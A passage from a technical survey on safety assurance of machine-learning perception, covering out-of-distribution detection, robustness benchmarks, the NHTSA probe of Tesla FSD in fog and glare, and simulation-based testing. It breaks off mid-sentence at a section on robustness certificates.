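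Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The features are the numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. The developer runs the training images through the network, computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. For a new image with features z, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

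d² = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix rescales each direction by its usual variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the average in the first feature has d² = 1, while one 2 units away in the second has d² = 16 and is far more suspicious.

Density models learn the probability density of the training inputs, and the detector flags inputs where it is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example where this goes wrong. Familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives a random unfamiliar value a lower density than a random familiar one 86 percent of the time. A model wrongly centred far below zero does so 92 percent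 of the time. The perfect model flags a value of −3 because it is rare among familiar values, but it is even rarer among unfamiliar ones. Good detection depends on the ratio of the two densities, and the training data determine only the familiar one.

Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on the same kind of data as the main model, so it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector scores each image by the average squared difference between its original and rebuilt pixels. According to Hodge and colleagues, this method works less well near the edge of the training distribution, and adding a Mahalanobis distance improves it. Smooth images can also be easy to rebuild even when they are unfamiliar, so the method may work poorly in dense fog.

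Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which use the model itself for detection, from wrappers, which put a second algorithm around it. A filter needs little extra computation, but its performance depends on the model's. If the network did not learn to respond to some feature of a sign during training, a filter will usually miss that feature too.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The figures of 86 and 92 percent in the density example are AUROC values. AUROC here is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one.

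A second common measure is FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 percent. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that are also accepted. An engineer would naturally read FPR95 the other way, as the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. The two versions agree when the result is 5 percent but can otherwise differ, so anyone who compares published figures has to check which class counts as positive.

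Even a detector with 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.019,

or about 2 percent. A camera that records 108,000 frames an hour would cause around 103 real alarms and 5,395 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

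The car could wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. This would cut false alarms to one in 8,000 frames if successive frames were independent. However, they are not independent, and waiting also delays the reaction to real alarms.

The example assumes a very good detector. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, detecting 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs with 5 percent false alarms requires an AUROC of 0.99. Under the same assumption, lowering the AUROC to 0.95 raises false alarms to 25 percent at the same detection rate.

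### Results for near and far shifts

*OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, treats one data set as familiar and takes unfamiliar images from data sets with other classes. In a near shift, only the classes change, as when a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is given images from CIFAR-100. In a far shift, the style of the images also changes visibly.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a second signal to a Mahalanobis detector and compares the result with the best existing detectors. The table gives AUROC values for three image networks.

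| Network | Near, best existing | Near, with added signal | Far, best existing | Far, with added signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8007 | 0.8109 | 0.9329 | 0.9226 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7817 | 0.7823 | 0.9574 | 0.9545 |
| Swin-T | 0.7970 | 0.8086 | 0.9367 | 0.9300 |

The added signal improves detection of near shifts by about one percentage point at most and slightly worsens detection of far shifts. An AUROC of 0.81 still means that the detector misranks about one in five pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image. If the scores are normally distributed, catching 95 percent of such near shifts would also flag 66 percent of familiar images. If one frame in 1,000 were unfamiliar, about one alarm in 700 would be real.

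The best method also varies with the network and the data. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that on ImageNet photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, plain softmax confidence wrongly accepted 55 percent of near and 35 percent of far images. The original Mahalanobis method did much worse, at 79 and 62 percent, although newer versions of it lead several columns of the table above. On CIFAR-100, *BootOOD* (2025) reports a near AUROC of 0.467 for a Mahalanobis ensemble, slightly worse than guessing.

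All the unfamiliar images in these tests show new classes, so the scores are weak evidence of how a detector would handle a familiar stop sign in fog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which covers nearly 40 methods, adds a "full-spectrum" test in which a detector has to accept familiar classes in altered conditions while still flagging new ones. All the methods performed significantly worse on this test, although training on artificially altered images helped. A car needs both abilities, because drivers will soon ignore a detector that flags every wet road.

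### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied a learner that receives n familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. They extended the analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Let R(h) be the average loss of a detector h on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, including the cost of misclassifying familiar ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm A, given a sample S, satisfies

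E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

The infimum is the lowest loss that any permitted detector can achieve. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Where the two overlap, the best threshold depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are and where they lie, and the training sample contains no information about either. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap. For detectors built from fully connected networks, and with no overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are far more possible colour photographs, even at a small size, than any data set could sample.

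They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They also found that detection is learnable when images clearly differ from the training images in both label and style. This is consistent with the better benchmark results for far shifts.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by allowing the necessary sample size to depend on the distribution. Detection can still be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it becomes learnable if the two are separated by a gap wider than some known distance τ. Their algorithm accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms decline as training examples cover more of the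 familiar region.

Filling that region is impractical for images because they have too many combinations of features to cover. Fog also thickens gradually, so no gap separates a slightly foggy stop sign from a very foggy one. The result applies more naturally to a new kind of object than to worsening weather.

### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's outputs and features are unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could flag dogs. The detector's AUROC was only 0.537. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to separate them.

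Output scores also fail because they measure uncertainty about which familiar label is right, which can be high for a familiar image and low for an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and fit more than one label. Output scores separated these ambiguous photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. ImageNet classifiers were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about ordinary test images. Across 14 models, output-score thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

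Li and colleagues estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real developer would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even for the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC on a difficult near shift was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is somewhat too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better. Practical detectors, however, performed well below the linear limit.

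The usual remedies have costs or limits.

- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10 percent.
- An extra "anything else" class works only for things similar to its training examples. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
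- Bayesian methods and ensembles become less useful as familiar data accumulate, because their members increasingly agree, also about images of new classes.

Guérin and colleagues object instead that even a perfect OOD detector would miss the model's errors on familiar inputs. They simulated such a detector in 54 tests with new classes, distorted images and adversarial attacks. In most of the tests with new classes, it missed more than 7 percent of the model's errors. It missed more errors in the tests with distorted images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs. When the researchers judged six real detectors by how well they caught the model's errors instead of unfamiliar images, the ranking changed.

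The tests included many unfamiliar images, so the 7 percent understates the problem for a system that rarely encounters them. If a sign detector misreads 1 percent of familiar frames, and one frame in 1,000 shows a sign from a class it was not trained on, a perfect OOD detector catches only 9 percent of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues want developers to keep the existing detectors but judge them by how many of the model's errors they catch, which requires only labelled data and the model's outputs. They also fitted one detector without the training images that the model misclassified, which raised the share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent and left its precision at 68 percent. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same criterion in a study of how to choose thresholds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers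 cameras for aircraft landing, treats OOD detection and error detection as separate forms of monitoring.

Developers can count errors only in conditions for which they have labelled data, so a monitor tuned on known errors may fail in conditions that nobody recorded. Hodge and colleagues give the best argument for keeping OOD detection as well. A system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely, but its safety case gives no assurance outside the intended domain. It can therefore be reasonable to flag an input that the model happens to read correctly, because the test results do not support relying on the model outside that domain.

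Defenders can also point to larger models. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment in which the image-text model CLIP detected near-OOD images with over 90 percent accuracy when given the names of the unfamiliar classes. However, a developer who can name those classes in advance has already solved part of the problem, and the list will omit any class that nobody anticipated.

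*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the model's internal representation contains the features its output normally relies on. Those features can be absent even when the image looks valid and the output is confident.

### Detection in the safety lifecycle

Hodge and colleagues find uses for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection long before a system goes into service. At the specification stage, engineers should set a numerical target, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also have to design the response to an alarm, since a fallback or a call for human help affects the architecture of the whole system.

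During data collection, detectors can reveal gaps in the data, wrong labels and images that do not belong. Wrong labels also weaken the detectors. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 methods in which performance fell clearly when the training labels were unreliable, and many methods could not separate misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. During training and verification, OOD detection can reveal regions of the ODD that the model has not learned, and the developer can then collect more data or narrow the ODD.

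Operating conditions can change suddenly, as when the lights fail in a robot's warehouse, or slowly, as when crops grow around an agricultural robot. During a slow change, each frame may look normal on its own, so a monitor has to compare batches of recent data with the training data. If an alarm leads to retraining, the developer also has to update the detector and the safety case.

Verifying a numerical target is harder than setting one. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary data but have no representative sample of unknown inputs on which to measure its detection rate. A detection rate measured on one collection of unfamiliar images may not hold for another.

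Simpler checks can have a measurable effect. Suppose a component is intended for Germany and half of its out-of-scope use happens abroad. If the vehicle detects 99 percent of those cases from its position, it catches at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope use. The 50 percent is an estimate, but an engineer can support it with data on where people drive. This approach works for parts of the operational design domain (ODD) that another sensor can measure, but it doesn't catch errors within the intended scope, such as misreading a stop sign in Munich because the model learned it badly.

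Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time can still fail at a moment that causes serious harm, and most research examines only the component, not how a missed input affects the vehicle. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle new classes tends to make it less tolerant of harmless noise. An alarm that arrives after the car has acted is useless, yet very few of the papers they reviewed report running times, and fewer still consider the worst case.

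### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires the driver to remain in control. Its degradation detector should recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and alert the driver. Fog and low sun are ordinary road conditions that training data may well include, so the question here is whether the camera image is still good enough to drive by.

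The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after a 2021 Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on the site CarComplaints, the agency started with that crash and three others. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents.

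TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reports that Tesla told NHTSA that FSD should detect visibility problems and alert drivers. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The conditions that kept FSD from detecting vehicles therefore also kept it from alerting drivers in time to compensate. Tesla updated the degradation detector after the pedestrian's death, but according to Jalopnik, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

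These figures do not give a detection rate, because NHTSA selected only crashes and so excluded drives on which the alert came in time. The crash count is also uncertain, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search, and the agency suspects under-reporting.

The investigation was still open in late July 2026. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Electrek, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. One request was for the records behind an internal document whose title, translated back from the Chinese, is roughly "Radar saves us". Tesla had announced in 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y. The agency is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the degradation alert, from red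 to yellow with no sound.

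## Robustness measured by altered inputs and searches for failure

NHTSA learned from crashes how Tesla's system behaves in fog and glare. Developers can look for such failures earlier. They can distort recorded images, collect new data, search for small input changes that cause an error, or simulate dangerous situations, and then count how often the component fails.

Robustness means continuing to perform correctly under a stated range of changes to the input, but some definitions leave out the range. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a list of definitions on the European Defence Agency's website, defines it as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No test can establish that, because nobody can list all circumstances. An engineer can test a narrower claim, such as that a sign detector reads 99 percent of stop signs correctly in fog with at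 least 100 metres of visibility.

### Average and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate average performance under change from the worst case. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. If c is a corruption, such as fog or sensor noise, from a set C, then corruption robustness is the average accuracy on corrupted images:

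E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)].

The average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness, in its usual form, is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every change δ within a budget b:

P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b).

Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 small changes on each of 1,000 signs, and the detector misreads each sign under exactly one of them. Its average accuracy is 99.9 percent and its worst-case accuracy is zero. The average is the relevant figure for rain and dust, which occur independently of the detector's weaknesses, while the worst case is the relevant figure for sabotage.

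Stability is a separate property, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. A detector that reads "80" in every frame is perfectly stable, even if most of those readings are wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure stability by how often the classification flips between successive frames of a slowly changing image sequence.

### Synthetic corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, which set the pattern for corruption tests. They applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, including blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. To make the types comparable, they divided a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

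CE(c) = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c),

and the overall score is the average over the 15 types.

ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 77 percent on this measure, with values from 57 percent for brightness to 89 percent for frosted-glass blur. On clean photographs it made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet, so corruption removed much of its advantage.

The score is useful for ranking networks, but it is not a failure probability. It weights all 15 types equally, however rare they are in use, and dividing by AlexNet's errors hides the absolute error rate. To fill in a functional profile, an engineer needs the separate values of E(s, c) and also has to work out what visibility in metres corresponds to "fog, severity 3".

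Recent driving studies apply the same kind of test to planners, which choose the car's path. *GraphWorld* (2026) uses nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes driving data with 27 corruptions at five severities. Its planner's average collision rate rose from 0.08 on clean data to 0.16–0.17 in synthetic snow, rain and fog. An older planner, SparseDrive, had rates of 0.30 to 0.36 in the same conditions. The test is open-loop, meaning the planner receives a fixed recording and its decisions don't affect what comes next.

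Whether a system appears robust can depend on the measure. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), planners without a language model, such as UniAD and VAD, stayed close to the reference path when the sensor data deteriorated. But a small deviation can be enough to cause a collision, and the group's relative collision scores rose as high as 908 percent in extreme weather. Scores near 100 percent indicate good robustness on this measure.

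### Naturally shifted data

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested classifiers on new, undistorted photographs. They collected 10,000 photographs by following the procedure behind the original test images as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, a similar period and the same instructions to annotators. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9 percent on the original images to 72.2 percent on the new ones, and sampling error could account for only about one percentage point of the drop. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, which nearly tripled its error rate.

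The classifiers kept almost the same ranking. Across the ImageNet models, the new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

with both in percent. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest new photographs, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Small decisions about which pictures to include can thus move a score by ten points. A row of a functional profile labelled "clear daylight" has the same weakness, because the label does not fix how hard the images are.

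Since better classifiers do better on almost any test set, a high score on shifted data does not show that a training method added robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the original and the shifted data, and β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach. If the straight line above serves as β, a model with 80 percent on the original photographs should reach 68.6 percent on the new ones. A model that reaches 70 percent has an effective robustness of 1.4 points.

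Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most methods designed to increase robustness did little against natural shifts. Larger and more varied training data helped with several of these shifts, though not consistently. At best, such data cut the accuracy drop on Recht and colleagues' photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. An engineer choosing a component should still check accuracy on the shifted data (acc₂), because a model can have high effective robustness and low accuracy.

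In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on the original test data also predicts accuracy on shifted data for satellite and wildlife images. The correlation was weaker for some synthetic distortions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Developers of medical systems therefore have particular reason to test at each new site. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other scanners, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia and retinal disease perform poorly on data from other hospitals or devices.

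Learned controllers can be just as sensitive. In the National Academies' example, a drone controller beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after a small change to the track.

### Small worst-case perturbations

To measure worst-case robustness, a tester sets a budget, such as a change of at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels in any pixel. A search algorithm then looks for changes within the budget that make the classifier fail, and the score is the classifier's accuracy on the altered inputs. This score can overstate robustness, since a better search may find changes that the first one missed. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new defences often failed quickly against new attacks. Only a robustness certificate, a proof that covers every change within the budget, can rule out missed failures.

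These tests address security and are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary variation. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, robustness to such attacks was uncorrelated with effective robustness on the new ImageNet photographs (r = −0.05). Training against small perturbations did help with neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person. On one video test, models trained this way were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But the training lowered overall accuracy so much that ResNet-50 models scored on average 8.5 points lower on those frames than they did without it.

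### Whether synthetic fog predicts real fog

Taori and colleagues also found that effective robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on the new photographs (r = 0.24). However, those photographs do not represent any particular weather, so there is no reason to expect simulated snow to predict performance on them.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) measured how closely networks' scores on synthetically corrupted images agreed with their scores on images taken in real adverse conditions. The networks, all trained on the Cityscapes data set, assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 to Cityscapes images. The real test used ACDC, a collection of street images taken at night and in fog, rain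 and snow.

| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not photograph shifted conditions. The figures support this for snow but not for fog or night. The correlation for fog is 0.349, so scores in synthetic fog account for about 12 percent of the variation between networks in real fog. The match for night is poor because the standard brightness corruption makes images brighter.

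Part of the 0.759 correlation may also reflect the networks' general quality, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a better network tends to do better on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting β, which helps explain why their correlation was so much lower.

Even a perfect correlation between scores on synthetic and real images would not give an engineer the failure probability. If real fog lowered every network's score by 20 points more than synthetic fog did, the correlation would be unchanged. Synthetic tests can help an engineer choose between two detectors for use in snow, but the engineer needs labelled images of real fog to fill in the fog row of a functional profile.

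### From recorded frames to a moving car

A test on recorded images treats each frame separately. In a moving car, a steering error changes the car's position and therefore the next image, so errors can build up or cancel out. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this effect on a Volkswagen Passat. They applied 41 camera distortions and 31 LiDAR distortions to recordings, then added those that ran fast enough to the car's live sensor data as it drove down a public street at 20 km/h.

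The camera images went to a neural network that outputs steering commands. The LiDAR data went to conventional software that groups points by their geometry, so only the camera results concern a learned component. The tests on recordings measured how far each distortion changed the steering angle, or what share of the original detections remained. The road tests started at the highest severity and reduced it after each failure.

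| Distortion | Average effect on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, sun glare | Squared steering change 1.27 | Steered too little in curves at severities 3 to 5 |
| Camera, raindrops | Squared steering change 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera, frosted-glass blur | Squared steering change 0.23 | Steered too much at severities 3 to 5 |
| Camera, high-pass filter | Squared steering change 0.10 | Collided at severity 5 |
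| LiDAR, random loss of points | 74 percent of detections kept | Completed the route at every severity |
| LiDAR, impulse noise | 96 percent of detections kept | Failed at every severity |

Tests on the recordings identified some dangerous distortions, such as sun glare. But they ranked raindrops as much worse than frosted-glass blur, although only the blur caused failures on the road. With LiDAR, vehicles sometimes vanished briefly from the software's output. These gaps barely lower the average share of vehicles detected but can destabilise the planner.

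The road tests provide limited evidence. They consisted of 119 runs on one street, roughly one for each combination of distortion and severity, so chance may explain some of the individual outcomes. Although the car was real, the distortions were still artificial.

The experiment also shows that the results depend on how the weather is modelled. A simple LiDAR fog model discards each point with a probability that grows with its distance d. It keeps a share exp(−αd) of the points, so with α = 0.02 per metre, 82 percent remain at 10 metres and 14 percent at 100 metres. With this model, 77 percent of the original detections remained on average. Two more elaborate fog models left 88 and 95 percent, but they were too slow to use in a moving car. The camera fog model was also too slow, so the study reports no road result for it.

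### Simulated scenarios and adaptive stress testing

Developers simulate dangerous scenes, such as a child running in front of a car, because staging them repeatedly on real roads would be unsafe. A scenario specifies the road, the weather, the other road users and how they behave over time. The simulator updates the scene in response to the car's actions, and the tester records collisions or the share of the route completed. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar scenario with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that any difference in performance comes from the unfamiliar element. The paper does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

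Most random scenarios are uneventful. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), instead searches for probable ways to fail. Their subject was a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. At each step t of a simulated encounter, the search chooses a disturbance aₜ, such as an unexpected manoeuvre by a pilot. It tries to maximise

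Σₜ log p(aₜ) − penalty,

where p(aₜ) is the probability of the disturbance. The penalty is zero if the encounter ends in a collision, and otherwise grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The search thus moves towards collisions, and among collisions towards the likelier ones. If one path to a collision has a total log probability of −8 and another −14, the first is about 400 times as probable and more urgent to fix.

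A search for failures produces a list of failures. The share of its runs that end in a collision is not a failure rate, because the search is designed to find collisions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also tests dangerous cases more often than they occur, but it keeps track of how much more often. For N test cases xᵢ, let F(xᵢ) be 1 if the component fails and 0 if it does not. The estimate is

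failure rate = (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), with w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x),

where the weight w compares how probable a case is in use with how probable it is in the test. It is the same kind of ratio that corrects conformal prediction for a changed mixture of conditions.

Suppose fog makes up 0.1 percent of use but half of 1,000 tests. Each fog test has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of the 500 fog tests fail and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is

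100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002,

or 0.02 percent. The unweighted rate would be 10 percent. Random sampling would need about 500,000 cases to include 500 in fog.

The saving applies only to fog. The tests estimate fog's contribution to the failure rate precisely, but the overall rate remains very uncertain. Each of the other 500 tests has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate from 0.02 to 0.22 percent. By the rule of three, 500 tests without a failure only show that the failure rate outside fog is below about 0.6 percent, which is 30 times the overall estimate.

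The weights must also reflect how common each density of fog is. Suppose half the fog tests used thick fog, all 100 failures occurred in those tests, and only a tenth of real fog is that thick. The failure rate in real fog is then 4 percent instead of 20 percent, and the correct overall estimate is 0.004 percent. As in conformal prediction, weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the tests.

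Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the principle to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, removing uneventful driving from the training data to make it "dense", and used weights to correct the resulting accident rate. They then tested a real automated car on closed tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If that factor carried over to fatal accidents, the 275 million miles of the classical calculation would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the weights depend on a model of how people drive, and because the surrounding vehicles were simulated, the tests did not cover whether the car's cameras could detect other vehicles in conditions such as fog.

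Later work has used adversarial traffic to test networks that drive from camera images. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), UniAD and VAD performed notably worse in this traffic than in steady traffic. The lower scores expose weaknesses, but estimating an accident rate from them would again require the probability of each manoeuvre in real traffic.

### What a simulator leaves out

Weights correct for how often a condition occurs, but not for how poorly the simulator reproduces it. If simulated fog is too thin, so that 100 of 500 tests fail when 300 would have failed in real fog, the estimated failure rate in fog is too low by a factor of three, and more runs in the same simulator will not reveal the error.

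*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that practitioners find it hard to reproduce lighting, shadows, reflections, material properties and sensor behaviour in simulation. A simulator can therefore be good enough for testing a planner but unsuitable for testing the detector that feeds it. The network in the car may also differ from the one in the simulator. To fit it to the vehicle's computer, developers store its parameters with less precision, remove some of them or train a smaller network to imitate it. The practitioners repeat their simulated tests after these changes.

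Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence, while one with unrealistic faults of its own causes false alarms, so engineers look for defects that the car does not have. They recommend stating separately which parts of a test were real: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's position, the vehicle's motion, and the computer that runs the software. For example, if a real car brakes for simulated pedestrians on a track, testers would list the vehicle's motion as real and the other road users as simulated.

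Their survey covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap. Only 61 report more than one relevant kind of measurement, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. Most of the others cannot show whether more realistic images make test results more accurate. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) directly compares the same kinds of test run in simulation, in two mixed set-ups and entirely in reality, with a small-scale vehicle indoors. Some failures that occurred in one set-up did not occur in another.

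### Neuron coverage

Developers also need to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary programs, a common measure is the share of the code that the tests execute. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If 1,000 images push 6,000 of 10,000 units above the threshold, coverage is 60 percent.

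The analogy with code is weak because a network's behaviour depends on combinations of units, whereas a line of code that no test has executed may contain a mistake. Two images that each activate a different half of the units give 100 percent coverage, but even 100 units that are either on or off have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Coverage also doesn't use the labels, so it is the same whether the network's answers are right or wrong.

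Experiments confirmed the doubts about neuron coverage. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural test images and the number of errors it revealed. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test images to raise neuron coverage. These images revealed fewer defects and were less natural. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a component has been tested enough. Coverage of the operating conditions is a better target, though they are hard to define.

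### Conditions that nobody thought to test

The main objection to all these methods is that they test only the conditions a tester has thought of. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street at dark traffic signals, and the remote staff who assist them appear to have been overwhelmed. A tester could easily think of a dark signal, but is less likely to foresee many cars needing help at once, and no test of a single car would reveal that problem.

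Searches can find some failures that the tester did not anticipate, because the tester supplies the individual conditions and the algorithm finds the combinations. For example, adaptive stress testing can find that a late warning and a slow pilot together cause a collision, even if no one suggested that combination. The search is limited to dangers that the simulator can represent.

Another reply is that a component that withstands many different changes will probably withstand others too. This is why Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions, which are meant to represent changes the network has never encountered. The evidence is mixed. They cite work in which training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types. But when Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their steering network on a wide mixture of artificial distortions, it became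 more robust to real rain, glare and dirt on the windscreen. They drove each condition only three times, though, and even three successes in a row are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63 percent.

Natural data avoid the problem in a different way, because they can contain conditions that nobody has named. Recht and colleagues found a drop in accuracy of more than ten points without specifying any cause in advance. But a random collection contains few examples of any rare condition, so failures under that condition can still have little effect on the average.

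## Robustness proved for a defined set of inputs

A robustness certificate proves that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a defined set, whereas a search for failures can miss some.

Let x₀ be a photograph of a stop sign and f_k(x) the score that a classifier gives to class k. A typical certificate covers the set S of all images in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε, and proves that

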